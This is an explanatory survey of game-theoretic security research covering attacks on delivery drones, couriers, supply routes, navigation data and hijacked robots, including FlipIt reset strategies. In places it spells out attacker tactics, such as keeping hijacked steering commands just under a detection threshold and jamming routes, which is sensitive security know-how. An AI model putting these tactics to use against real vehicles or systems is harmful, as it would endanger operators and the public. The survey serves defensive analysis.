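An attacker who picks one site and stays there can force a delivery time of at most 30 minutes, because the drone can take the other path. The drone stays on the short path only while the attack adds 10 minutes or less, which means while *p* is at most one third. Above that, the drone switches to the long path and delivery takes 30 minutes, so a more lethal site on the short path would not help the attacker.

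Sanjab and colleagues prove the general version. A fixed attacker should always choose a danger point on the shortest path, since otherwise the drone flies that path unharmed. The drone will accept the risk at some of these points and detour around others. The attacker chooses the point that gives the longest delivery time across both groups.

The attacker does better by picking the site at random for each drone. Suppose the attacker chooses the short path 74 per cent of the time. A drone on the short path is lost with probability 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37, so its expected delivery time is 20 + (0.37/0.63) × 20, or about 31.7 minutes. On the long path, the probability of loss is 0.26 × 0.25 = 0.065 and the expected time is 30 + (0.065/0.935) × 25, also about 31.7 minutes. With any other odds, one path would be quicker and the drone would take it.

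The gain of 1.7 minutes is small because the operator replaces drones quickly. If the replacement delay were an hour, the fixed attacker could still force only 30 minutes, but the unpredictable one could force about 41.5. In this example, spare drones and quick detection of losses help only against an attacker who keeps moving.

### When the drone should be unpredictable too

Sanjab and colleagues let only the attacker randomise. They point out that the drone would gain nothing by randomising because it moves second, when the attacker's probabilities are already fixed and known. Some single path is then at least as good for the drone as any random choice among paths.

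A real operator rarely knows those odds. If the drone in the example always took the long path, an attacker who noticed would move there and raise the average to 38.3 minutes. Always taking the short path would be worse, at 40 minutes. But if the drone chooses at random for each attempt, with about a 30 per cent chance of taking the short path, its average cannot exceed about 31.7 minutes whatever the attacker does. The attacker can force that same average, which follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem.

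The odds of choosing each path also matter. If the drone tossed a fair coin at each attempt, an attacker who always waited on the short path could raise the average time to 33.3 minutes, which is longer than if the drone always took the long path against the same attacker.

As in the zero-sum version of the robot's game, the operator cannot deter attacks and can only limit the damage. The attacker in the model also has a single motive. A thief who wants the parcel would care about capturing one drone, not about how long the customer waits.

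The same equations apply when the drone is the intruder and the player waiting for it is defending a site. Sanjab and colleagues cite the incidents at Gatwick airport in Britain as an example. *MLN-EIGS* (2026) also makes the interceptor the defender, in a game where police units try to catch an attacker fleeing by road. The police score 1 for an interception and 0 for an escape, so they maximise the probability of a catch.

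### Players who misjudge times and risks

Rational players in the drone game compare average delivery times. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments, describes how people often judge risks differently. People compare a result with a reference point, such as a promised delivery time, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A drone has no such biases, but Sanjab and colleagues argue that a human operator designs the policy it follows.

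In most of the simulations, arriving *t* minutes early is worth *t*^0.6 to the operator, and arriving *t* minutes late is worth −2.5 × *t*^0.6. Being sixteen minutes late is only about 2.3 times as bad as being four minutes late, so an operator who expects to be late will take a risky shortcut. The probability formula gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.2 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.6.

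Sanjab and colleagues tested this on a small network with eight danger points in three rows, which gave the drone 18 paths. They drew the flight times at random, set the attack success probabilities between 0.3 and 0.8, and used a replacement delay of 5. When both players were rational, the attacker attacked one of three danger points, with probabilities of 48, 31 and 21 per cent. The drone chose a path that crossed only the least likely of the three targets, and the expected delivery time was about 23. From the flight times they list, the shortest path would take about 17 without an attacker, but about 29 against this attacker.

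| Who misjudges | Expected delivery time | Change from the rational case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | about 23 | |
| Both players, target time 15 | about 21 | −7.5% |
| Both players, target time 30 | about 26 | +14.4% |
| Operator only, probabilities badly distorted | about 28 | +21.5% |

The second row shows that misjudgement can help the operator. With a 15-minute target, the operator expects to be late and risks the shortest path. The attacker counts every minute beyond 15 as a gain and prefers a safe gain to a large one, so it tends to cover the last row of danger points, which every path must cross. This makes the shortest path less dangerous than it would be against a rational attacker. With a 30-minute target, the attacker becomes more aggressive, the operator chooses longer and safer paths, and deliveries slow down.

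In the last row, the operator can barely tell dangerous paths from safe ones and flies through a point that the rational attacker is concentrating on. The attacker has planned for this mistake, so a rational operator facing the same attack would do better than in the first row. Sanjab and colleagues report that the rational operator's delivery time would be about 19.5, which is 30.3 per cent less than the misjudging operator's.

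These results come from one small network with one set of flight times, and Sanjab and colleagues chose the strength of the biases. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the model. *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Cyber-Physical Security of Drone Delivery Systems* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2017) uses an earlier version of the game, in which an operator who exaggerated losses more took the shortest path 81 per cent of the time instead of 51 and had longer delivery times. In the later version, stronger exaggeration of losses reduced delivery times from 4.1 to 1.3 per cent above the rational result.

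### Driverless couriers against jammers

In the drone models, the operator sends one drone at a time, but Shah and Nagaraja (2019), in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*, simulated whole fleets of driverless delivery vans ("couriers"). The attacker tries to make as many deliveries late as possible by placing jamming units beside roads to overload the vans' cameras, laser scanners or ultrasound sensors. A jammed van makes an emergency stop and has to be towed clear, which delays it by ten minutes.

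The results cover ten cities, the number given in the abstract, although the introduction gives twelve. For London, Shah and Nagaraja had records of half a million courier deliveries from 2007, and for Beijing they had 75 million. For the other eight (Birmingham, Boston, Bristol, Cambridge in England, Chicago, Delhi, Edinburgh and Glasgow), they combined real road maps with synthetic delivery schedules based on London's.

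They compared nine ways of choosing which roads to attack. One picks roads at random. The betweenness attack picks the roads that lie on the largest share of shortest routes. Several others look for bottlenecks, the few roads that join one densely connected district to another. The couriers had three ways of choosing a route:

- Shortest-path routing takes the quickest way and serves as the case with no defence.
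- Inverse centrality routing avoids the roads that matter most to the network, such as those on many shortest routes.
- Mixnet routing, which borrows from systems for sending anonymous messages, gives every stretch of road a random score between 0 and 1 and takes the route with the lowest total.

Mixnet routing favours routes with few stretches of road but doesn't always choose the same one. Given a route of four stretches and a separate route of six, it picks the one with six about one time in seven. Each courier draws its own scores, so an attacker can't work out where a particular van will go.

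In London, 30 jamming units using the betweenness attack made about 70 per cent of deliveries late when couriers took the shortest paths, but none when they used Mixnet routing. The 70 per cent figure is surprisingly high, because each ambush delayed a van by only ten minutes and the average delivery window was 2.2 hours. A van that would otherwise arrive at the start of the window would need more than 13 ambushes to miss it. The delays add up because a courier's tour lasts about eleven hours and crosses the same few important roads many times.

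An attacker can respond to Mixnet routing by attacking other roads. Shah and Nagaraja report the share of late deliveries that were critically late, meaning the delay exceeded half the delivery window. The table gives this share for the betweenness attack, which was the worst of the nine for shortest-path routing in every city, and for whichever attack was worst for Mixnet routing.

| City | Shortest path, betweenness attack | Mixnet, betweenness attack | Mixnet, worst attack |
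|---|---|---|---|
| London | 65% | 1% | 30% |
| Beijing | 94% | 10% | 54% |
| Birmingham | 96% | 2% | 13% |
| Boston | 97% | 0% | 9% |
| Bristol | 85% | 25% | 77% |
| Cambridge | 100% | 75% | 89% |
| Chicago | 34% | 1% | 62% |
| Delhi | 98% | 3% | 68% |
| Edinburgh | 81% | 1% | 66% |
| Glasgow | 94% | 6% | 52% |

The last column is the fairer test of Mixnet routing, because an attacker can adapt. In that column, Mixnet routing still does better than shortest-path routing everywhere except Chicago, but it is not the near-complete solution it appears to be in the middle column. The measure is imperfect, because a large share of the late deliveries may still be a small number.

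Some defences were worse than none. In Edinburgh, an attack on roads around the best-connected junctions caused very few late deliveries when couriers took the shortest paths, but about 70 per cent were late under Mixnet routing, which relied on those roads. Against the betweenness attack, inverse centrality routing also caused more late deliveries than the shortest paths did in Beijing, Birmingham, Bristol and Edinburgh. Defences move traffic onto other roads, and in a city with few alternatives the detours can cause more delay than the ambushes they avoid.

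In London, Beijing and Boston, Shah and Nagaraja found an equilibrium in which the couriers always use Mixnet routing and the attacker always uses one particular attack. The other seven cities had no such equilibrium. In Edinburgh, for example, the couriers respond to the betweenness attack by adopting Mixnet routing. The attacker then targets the best-connected junctions, the couriers change routing again, and the attacker returns to the betweenness attack. The true equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies, as with the delivery robot, although Shah and Nagaraja treat the cycle itself as an equilibrium.

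The paper concludes that attackers have the upper hand in most cases. Against Mixnet routing, 10 to 30 coordinated units could still delay at least 20 to 50 per cent of deliveries in many cities. The equipment would cost roughly £9,000 per unit, or about £250,000 for a whole city, according to an estimate the paper describes as a rough plausibility check.

Shah and Nagaraja regard their results as a best case for fleet operators because they left out traffic congestion, which would make more deliveries late. But they also assume that the couriers belong to different companies and do not coordinate, which favours the attacker because the couriers do not know where ambushes have succeeded. A single operator would see dozens of vans stop at the same 30 places, and could route the others around them or call the police.

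### Does random routing fail on real roads?

Shah and Nagaraja also describe a courier that turns at random at each junction. They say that the 2017 drone paper proved this strategy optimal, and that it works poorly on real road networks. Their account seems to contradict the drone model.

The 2017 proof by Sanjab and colleagues concerns the probability that the operator uses each complete path from warehouse to customer. This probability depends on the path's length and dangers, and may be zero if the path is too long or too dangerous. In their simulation, the rational operator was less likely to use the shortest path than either of two others, because an attack at one danger point on it had an 80 per cent chance of success.

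Optimal play in the 2017 game may involve no randomness. The game assumes that the police clear a path after a successful attack, so the replacement drone is safe, and it leaves out the replacement delay. The 20-minute path in the earlier example therefore averages at most 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 minutes. The long path takes at least 30 minutes, so the drone should always take the short one.

A vehicle that turns at random has no such plan. On a straight road ten blocks long, it would travel 100 blocks on average before reaching the far end, even with no attacker. Couriers would be very unlikely to meet their deadlines this way. Shah and Nagaraja report routing results only for shortest-path routing, inverse centrality routing and their best defence, Mixnet routing, which is also random. They therefore give no figures to support the claim.

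The two results therefore don't conflict. Random routes can be optimal when someone calculates the odds of taking each one from the map and the attacker's options, but the proof doesn't support making turns at random.

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) more directly tests calculated random routes on real roads. The researchers developed their model with the US Office of Naval Research for vehicles that carry supplies through hostile territory. The attacker has a limited budget and chooses which stretches of road to attack, while the planner chooses a route without seeing the attacker's choice. An attack on a bridge destroys a passing vehicle half the time, and an attack on any other stretch does so one time in five. Attacks close to the start or the destination use up more of the budget; otherwise, the attacker could wait at a point that every route must cross.

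There are far too many possible routes to list, so Černý and colleagues use the double oracle method. The program starts with a few routes and attack plans and solves that small game. It then finds the best route against the attacker's current mixture of plans and the best attack against the planner's current mixture of routes, adds both to the game, and solves it again. It stops when neither side can gain much from a new option. On maps with up to 56,000 junctions and other points, this took between about a second and a few minutes.

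The table gives the probability that the vehicle arrives when the attacker has the largest budget.

| Journey | Fastest route | Fixed route planned around attacks | Calculated random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 1.6% | no better route exists | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 8% | 20% | 71% |

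The figures for fixed routes are easy to check. On the fastest route from Miramar, the attacker can hit five bridges, and the vehicle survives all five attacks with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is harder to reproduce. Černý and colleagues also report that a vehicle using the random routes would face no attacks 14 per cent of the time and one attack 86 per cent of the time, which implies that about 57 per cent arrive, still far more than 10 per cent.

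The comparison assumes that the attacker knows a fixed route exactly. This is reasonable for a daily supply run, but an attacker who had never seen the vehicle would stop it less often on a fixed route than the table shows. Geography matters, as it did for the couriers. The road from Twentynine Palms has bottlenecks that the vehicle can't avoid, so even the best mixture of routes gets it through less than a third of the time.

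The planner also has to estimate the attacker's budget. In the Ukrainian case, a plan made for the weakest attacker succeeded 42 per cent of the time against the strongest, instead of 71 per cent. Overestimating the budget can also lower the success rate. On the road from Miramar, a plan made for the strongest attacker succeeded 57 per cent of the time against an attacker with half the budget, while a plan made for the weaker attacker succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

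### Attacks on the map instead of the vehicle

An attacker can also delay vehicles without going near them, by feeding false reports to their navigation service. Researchers once dragged a cart of phones running Google Maps slowly along a street, which made the service register a traffic jam and send drivers elsewhere. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) models this as a game between an attacker who adds false delays to roads and a detector that decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. The attacker tries to make total travel time as long as possible, while the detector's objective is to keep it short, with a fixed penalty for each false alarm.

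Larger lies divert more traffic but are easier to spot, so the attacker has a reason to hold back even without a budget. Detection is difficult because the diverted cars cause real traffic jams, which the detector has to distinguish from the false ones. Eghtesad and colleagues solve the game with a version of the double oracle method. In each round, they use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the current mixture of detectors, then a new detector against the current mixture of attackers.

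They tested the detector on the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and on two smaller artificial networks. Total travel time was 14 per cent lower than with the best alternative defence in Sioux Falls, and 4 and 34 per cent lower on the artificial networks. The detector also remained effective against two simpler kinds of attack that were not used in its training. Under the worst attack they could find, travel time in Sioux Falls still appears to have risen by 38 per cent. The wording leaves some doubt, because the results section has the detector limiting the increase "by" 38 per cent, while the conclusion has it limiting increases "to" 34 per cent.

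The model assumes that one correct alarm ends the attack permanently. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a navigation service could do this by blocking reports from untrusted sources, or by falling back on historical averages and trusted road sensors. But a service relying on historical averages could miss real traffic jams, and the model's fixed penalty for a false alarm may not account for the resulting delays.

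## What if the hacker can take control of the agent without being seen?

The attackers in the drone and road models destroyed or delayed vehicles, but none took over the controls. Suppose instead that a hacker steals the password to the delivery robot's control system. The hacker can now send the robot anywhere, and the operator may notice nothing until a parcel goes missing. The operator can remove any intruder by reinstalling the software and changing the password, but each reset takes time, and the operator can't tell beforehand whether there is an intruder.

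*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) uses a game to work out how often a defender should do this. Two players compete over time for control of one resource, such as a computer, a password or an encryption key. Most of these researchers worked for RSA, a security company that had suffered a targeted attack in 2011, as *FlipThem*, a later extension of the game, points out.

Van Dijk and colleagues explain the rules by giving each player a button and a light that the other player can't see. Pressing the button has a cost and always gives the player control of the resource. The light flashes only if the other player had control until then, so a player can find out who holds the resource only by making a move. A player's payoff is the fraction of time spent in control minus the average cost of the moves.

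### How often to reset the robot

The operator's move is to reset the robot, at a cost of *k*₀, and the hacker's move is to break into it, at a cost of *k*₁. Both costs are measured in days of control, so a reset with a cost of 0.1 is as bad for the operator as losing the robot for a tenth of a day.

Suppose the operator resets the robot at regular intervals, *α*₀ times a day, and the hacker breaks in at regular intervals, *α*₁ times a day. Each picks the time of the first move at random, so neither can predict the other's moves. If the operator moves at least as often as the hacker, a break-in falls at a random point between two resets. It gives the hacker control for half the interval on average, or 1/(2*α*₀) days. This leads to two payoffs:

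operator's payoff = 1 − *α*₁/(2*α*₀) − *k*₀*α*₀

hacker's payoff = *α*₁ × (1/(2*α*₀) − *k*₁)

The bracket in the hacker's payoff is the profit from one break-in. If it is positive, the hacker should break in more often, and if it is negative, the hacker should stop. The profit must be zero for the hacker to have no reason to change, so the operator must reset at the rate *α*₀ = 1/(2*k*₁).

The operator's rate must also be the best reply to the hacker's. At the margin, each extra reset reduces the hacker's time in control by *α*₁/(2*α*₀²) and costs the operator *k*₀. Setting these equal and substituting the operator's rate gives *α*₁ = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²). At these rates the hacker has control for a fraction *k*₀/(2*k*₁) of the time, and the operator spends the same amount on resets. The operator's payoff is therefore 1 − *k*₀/*k*₁, and the hacker's is zero.

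This equilibrium holds when resets are cheaper than break-ins. If break-ins are cheaper, the two players swap places in the formulas.

| Cost of a reset | Cost of a break-in | Resets per day | Break-ins per day | Operator in control | Operator's payoff | Hacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 93.75% | 0.875 | 0 |
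| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.08 | 93.75% | 0.875 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3125 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the operator resets the robot about every 19 hours and the hacker breaks in about every three days. If the cost of a reset is halved, the hacker breaks in half as often, while the operator resets at the same rate because that rate depends only on the hacker's cost. Doubling the cost of a break-in helps the operator just as much. The operator then resets half as often, but break-ins fall to a quarter of their former rate. In the robot's checking game, by contrast, a harsher penalty let more attacks through.

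In the bottom row, the hacker has the lower cost per move and controls the robot seven-eighths of the time. The operator's payoff is zero, so abandoning the robot would be no worse.

### Announcing the schedule

As in the checking game, the operator does better by committing to a rate that the hacker can verify. In the case with costs of 0.1 and 0.4, if the operator commits to slightly more than 1.25 resets a day, every break-in costs the hacker more than it gains, so the hacker gives up. The operator resets almost as often as before but keeps control all the time, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to nearly 0.875.

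Van Dijk and colleagues show that an operator can gain by announcing a reset rate high enough to drive the hacker out, even when a break-in costs less than a reset, down to about 54 per cent as much. With a reset cost of 0.4 and a break-in cost of 0.3, the operator gets nothing in the ordinary equilibrium but about 0.33 by announcing five resets every three days. Below about 54 per cent, driving the hacker out costs more than it is worth. They conclude that defenders should lower the cost of resets, and they see great potential in virtual machines, simulated computers that an operator can rebuild from a clean copy much more easily than a physical one.

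The operator can let the hacker know how often it resets the agent, but not when. If the resets come at regular intervals and each break-in reveals the time of the last one, the hacker can predict all the later resets and break in straight after each. At 1.25 resets a day, the hacker has control almost all the time and a payoff of 1 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, while the operator has a payoff of about −0.125. To drive this hacker out, the operator must reset more than 1/*k*₁ = 2.5 times a day, which leaves the operator a payoff of 0.75.

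Random gaps make the next reset harder to predict. If a reset is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was, knowing the time of the last one doesn't help the hacker. But a break-in is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the hacker keeps control for twice as long on average as with the same number of evenly spaced resets. The operator again needs 2.5 resets a day.

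In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better with a compromise, waiting a fixed time after each reset and then a random time. When a break-in cost four times as much as a reset, as it does for the robot, the defender's payoff rose from 0.75 to 0.858. For the robot, the fixed wait would be about 11.5 hours and the random wait would average a little over five.

Even the compromise depends on the hacker finding out about resets only by breaking in. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that someone with a stolen password can test it at any time by trying to log in. A hijacker steering the robot would notice a reset immediately and could break in again at once, then control the robot until the next reset. The compromise resets the robot every 0.70 days on average, so this hacker would gain 0.70 from each break-in at a cost of 0.4. To make break-ins unprofitable, the operator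 would have to go back to more than 2.5 resets a day. Players can also adapt their timing as they learn. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to do this.

### Should the robot obey?

Between resets, the robot keeps receiving commands. The forgery check described earlier can't protect it, because a hijacked control system sends its commands with the genuine password. The robot has to decide whether to obey a command that may come from the defender or the hacker, or to rely on its own navigation.

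Let *h* be the robot's belief that a hacker has control of the system. Obeying a genuine command improves the robot's payoff by *V* compared with ignoring it, and obeying a hostile one lowers it by *L*. On average, obeying gains the robot (1 − *h*)*V* − *hL*. This is positive as long as

*h* < *V*/(*V* + *L*)

Suppose the robot gains 1 by obeying a genuine command. If the command is to take a different street, and obeying a hostile version would lose the robot 2, it should obey when *h*, the probability that a hacker has control, is below a third. If the command is to open the lid away from the customer's address, and obeying a hostile version would lose it 10, it should obey only when *h* is below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. A robot that knows only that hackers have control 12.5 per cent of the time should therefore take the detour but keep its lid shut.

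The rule assumes that the robot can ignore a command and still do something reasonable. If the robot would crash without instructions, ignoring a genuine command does great harm, so *V* is large and the robot should obey even when it quite strongly suspects that a hacker sent the command.

### When obedience attracts hackers

*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) applies this reasoning to devices that take commands from the cloud, or remote computers reached over the internet. It uses a signalling game, in which one player with private information sends a message and another decides how to respond. The sender is whoever controls the cloud, either its administrator or an attacker, and only the sender knows which. The device sees whether a command is high-risk or low-risk and decides whether to trust it.

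A signalling game normally starts with a fixed probability that the sender is hostile. Pawlick and colleagues take this probability from FlipIt, as the share of time the attacker controls the cloud. But that share depends on what control is worth, which depends on whether the device obeys the cloud. They therefore look for solutions to the two games that are consistent with each other, and call the pair a Gestalt equilibrium.

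The delivery robot shows how the two games interact. Suppose that a day's control is worth 1 to each side if the robot obeys every command, and that a reset costs the operator 0.1 and a break-in costs the hacker 0.4. If the robot ignores risky commands, control is worth only 0.8 to the operator and 0.4 to the hacker. FlipIt's outcome depends on the cost of a move relative to the value of control, which is now 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for the operator and 0.4/0.4 = 1 for the hacker. The hacker's share therefore falls to 0.125/(2 × 1), or 6.25 per cent.

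A robot that obeys risky commands therefore faces a hacker in control 12.5 per cent of the time, which is above its limit of 9.1 per cent, so it should stop obeying. Once it stops, the hacker's share falls to 6.25 per cent, and it should start obeying again. This cycle ends if the robot obeys 40 per cent of risky commands, chosen at random. Control is then worth 0.88 to the operator and 0.64 to the hacker, and the robot has no reason to change because the hacker's share is exactly at its limit of 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent.

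This calculation assumes that the hacker sends risky commands as often as the operator does. Otherwise, a risky command would be evidence of a hijacking, and the robot would need to update its belief. Pawlick and colleagues concentrate on cases in which both senders choose the same kind of command, so the choice doesn't reveal who sent it. In the case they solve, both send high-risk commands when the attacker's share is low and low-risk commands when it is high, and the device obeys in both situations. They find the equilibrium by plotting the two relationships and seeing where they cross, but they leave open when such an equilibrium must exist.

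They also describe how a driverless car could tell the two kinds of command apart. The car calculates the steering angle that would bring it back to the centre of its lane and compares this with the angle the cloud requests. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the car treats the command as high-risk.

A patient hijacker could exploit this filter. Suppose the car corrects its steering by 0.1 radians for each metre it has drifted, and the threshold is 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. A hijacker who always requests 0.05 radians more than the car's own angle never crosses the threshold. Under the steering equations in the paper, the car settles half a metre from the centre of the lane, where its own correction cancels the extra angle. A lower threshold would reduce the drift, but the car would also treat more of the administrator's commands as high-risk.

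### Taking over a machine in motion

In FlipIt, an hour of control is worth the same whenever it comes, but control of a moving machine matters much more when the machine is already off course. *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) therefore combines a takeover game with a dynamical system, a mathematical description of how a machine's state changes from one moment to the next. The state, such as a drone's distance from its planned course, affects both the damage in each step and the penalty for a takeover. The game is zero-sum, and if both players move in the same step, their moves cancel out.

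In each step, each player weighs the cost of moving against Δ, the extra damage the operator will suffer from then on if the hacker has control in the next step. Let *d* be the operator's cost of a move and *a* the hacker's. When Δ is larger than both, each player decides at random whether to move, with the following probabilities.

| | Operator moves | Hacker moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator in control** | 1 − *a*/Δ | *d*/Δ |
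| **Hacker in control** | *a*/Δ | 1 − *d*/Δ |

Each entry makes the other player indifferent, as in the checking game. For example, while the operator has control, an attack succeeds only if the operator doesn't move. An attacking hacker therefore gains Δ with probability *a*/Δ, an average gain of *a*, which equals the cost of the attack.

Suppose Δ is 10, the operator's cost is 2 and the hacker's is 4. While the operator has control, the operator defends in 60 per cent of steps and the hacker attacks in 20 per cent. The hacker takes over when they attack and the operator doesn't defend, which happens in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, of steps. While the hacker has control, the operator tries to retake the drone in 40 per cent of steps and the hacker doesn't resist in 20 per cent, so the operator also succeeds in 8 per cent. The two chances of a takeover are always equal in the mixed equilibrium.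 If the numbers stayed constant, each side would eventually have control half the time, even though the operator's cost is lower.

Banik and Bopardikar simulated a machine that an operator steers by accelerating it, with a hijacker who sends no commands. They gave the hijacker control at step 10 of a 100-step game. Averaged over 500 runs, control then moved back towards the operator. They call this recovery, but it doesn't mean the hijacker has permanently lost control. If the numbers in the table stayed constant, the average would move from complete hijacker control towards an even split and stop there.

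The result was different for machines that become unstable without steering. In one simulation, the machine's deviation grew by 10 per cent in every step without control. The damage from a takeover then grew without limit as the game got longer, and the equilibrium approached one in which the operator always defends and the hacker never attacks. This happens because *a*/Δ and *d*/Δ both shrink towards zero as Δ grows. The more damage a takeover would do, the less often the hacker attempts one, because the operator is almost certain to be defending.

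In the one-dimensional version, the players' strategies don't depend on how far the machine has deviated, because Banik and Bopardikar make the damage and both takeover costs proportional to the square of the deviation. Doubling a drone's distance off course quadruples the damage and the takeover costs, so both players move with the same probabilities as before. If the costs were constant, the operator would defend more often as the drone moved further off course.

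The 2022 paper claims that both players always mix in this way. *FlipDyn with Control* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2023) corrects this by adding the cases in which a takeover does less damage than a move costs. If Δ is no larger than the hacker's cost, the hacker doesn't attack. If Δ is larger than the hacker's cost but no larger than the operator's, the hacker attacks and the operator lets it happen. The 2023 paper also lets both players choose how to steer, and penalizes hard steering. Another extension, *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), lets a takeover spread from one part of a network to the next.

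Banik's (2023) doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *Adversarial Modeling in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers complete takeover as well as milder threats, such as an opponent who may be either harmless or hostile. Complete takeover is the hardest of these to survive, but FlipDyn removes one of its main difficulties by assuming that both players can always see who is in control. In FlipIt, takeovers are hidden. Banik and Bopardikar planned to relax FlipDyn's assumption in later work.

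### When a reset fails

Both games assume that a defender who moves unopposed always regains control. A hijacker who controls a real robot could block the reset, for example by falsely reporting that the robot has installed new software. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a version of FlipIt in which moves succeed only some of the time, but they don't solve it.

Suppose each reset of the robot removes a hijacker with probability *q*. A break-in then gives the hacker control for an average of half the interval between resets plus (1 − *q*)/*q* further intervals. To make break-ins unprofitable, the operator must reset more than (1/*q* − ½)/*k*₁ times a day. If half the resets fail, this minimum rate triples from 1.25 to 3.75, and the operator's payoff with commitment falls from about 0.875 to about 0.625. If the hijacker can block every reset, one break-in gives permanent control, and no reset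 schedule can deter the hacker. The operator then needs a way to reset the robot that doesn't depend on the hijacked software, such as a physical switch.

Some resets also work against one kind of attack but fail against another. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a defender who can either patch a machine or reinstall its software. Patching costs less, but it won't remove an attacker who got in through a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reinstalling the software may not fix the flaw either. If the hacker can use it again, the next break-in will cost less, and the operator will have to reset more often than the cost of the first break-in suggested.

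FlipIt also measures the hacker's gain by time in control, which suits a spy who wants to keep reading messages but not a thief who needs only five minutes. Suppose a hacker with a break-in cost of 0.4 can steal a parcel worth 0.3 immediately after breaking in. The hacker then needs only 0.1 from time in control to break even, so the operator has to reset more than five times a day to prevent a profit. If the parcel is worth more than 0.4, the hacker profits before any reset can take place, and the operator must make break-ins harder or keep valuable parcels out of the robot.

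Several extensions relax the assumption of one resource and two players. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds an insider to the periodic game, and *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) gives both sides fixed budgets for a contest over several machines. *FlipThem* covers systems with several resources, where the attacker may need to capture all of them or only one. If a hacker holds each of two passwords 12.5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the hacker controls a robot 1.6 per cent of the time when it requires both passwords and about 23 per cent of the time when it accepts either.

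## What do simulations of network intrusions show about rational defenders?

In FlipIt, the players fight over a single resource. A hacker who breaks into a company, however, usually starts with one or two machines and works towards the valuable ones, while the defender decides which machines to examine, clean or cut off. Researchers have no formula for the payoffs of such a contest, so they simulate it. The simulated defenders generally lose less by planning for an opponent who reacts than by following a routine, but they rarely keep the intruder out. How much less they lose depends heavily on the penalty the researchers assign to each move.

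### One step at a time

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator of this kind and applies it to Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure that US agencies attribute to China. The network starts with ten machines and can grow to 20, and the game lasts 30 steps. Three of the machines are domain controllers, servers that manage passwords and permissions for the others. The attacker begins with control of 40 per cent of the company's machines and owns five outside computers connected to the network.

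The simulator records six facts about each machine: its operating system, its software version, whether the attacker has hijacked it, a score for how unusual its traffic looks, whether the attacker knows about it, and whether it is online. The defender sees the configurations and the traffic scores but not which machines are hijacked. The attacker knows which machines it has hijacked but can't see the traffic scores, and has to find a machine before attacking it. In each step the players choose their moves at the same time, and the simulator carries out the attacker's first.

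| Player | Move | Immediate payoff per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Clean a machine, which then does no work for a while | +0.30 if hijacked, −0.01 if not |
| Defender | Scan recent logs for unusual activity | −0.50 |
| Defender | Block or unblock a connection | −0.50 |
| Defender | Save a copy of the network's state | −0.50 |
| Defender | Restore the last saved copy, losing later work | −1.00 |
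| Defender | Upgrade software | −1.00 |
| Attacker | Probe for unknown machines | +0.10 for each one found |
| Attacker | Attack a known flaw | +1, or +10 through a domain controller |

Either player can also pass. The defender earns 1 for each task a machine completes, and the attacker takes 1 from the defender per step for each hijacked machine. Suppose the attacker probes, finds a file server and attacks it in the next step. If the defender notices the odd traffic and cleans the server three steps later, the attacker has collected about 3 for holding it, on top of the rewards for finding and capturing it. The defender loses the same 3, gets 0.30 back for the cleaning, and must wait before the server works again. The experiments then multiply some of these numbers by scaling factors, so the two sides' totals can't be compared.

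Ignoring lost working time, the payoffs favour cleaning machines at random over scanning first to find which ones need it. If *h* is the probability that a machine is hijacked, cleaning it gains the defender 0.30*h* − 0.01(1 − *h*) on average, which is positive once *h* exceeds about 3 per cent. At the opening rate of 40 per cent, cleaning a machine without scanning it gains 0.114 on average, while a scan reduces the payoff by 0.50.

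### How a program finds a strategy

A strategy in this game is a policy, a neural network that turns what a player has seen so far into the player's next move. There are too many policies to list in a payoff table, so Lanier and Vorobeychik use a version of the double oracle method, which earlier solved the route-planning and false-traffic games.

The delivery robot's game is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the program starts with a robot that always proceeds and a hacker who always refrains. The hacker's best response to this robot is to attack, so the program adds that move. In the enlarged game the hacker always attacks, and the robot's best response is to check, so the program adds checking. The table now includes every move, and in its solution, as before, the robot checks 60 per cent of commands and the hacker forges one in ten. Neither player has a better reply, so the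 program stops.

The steps are the same for a network game, but to fill in the table the program has to run the simulator many times for each pair of attack and defence policies. It also trains each new policy by reinforcement learning.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that the process ends in a Nash equilibrium of the full game if every new policy is an exact best response. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the process may stop even though a better attack exists, because training failed to find it.

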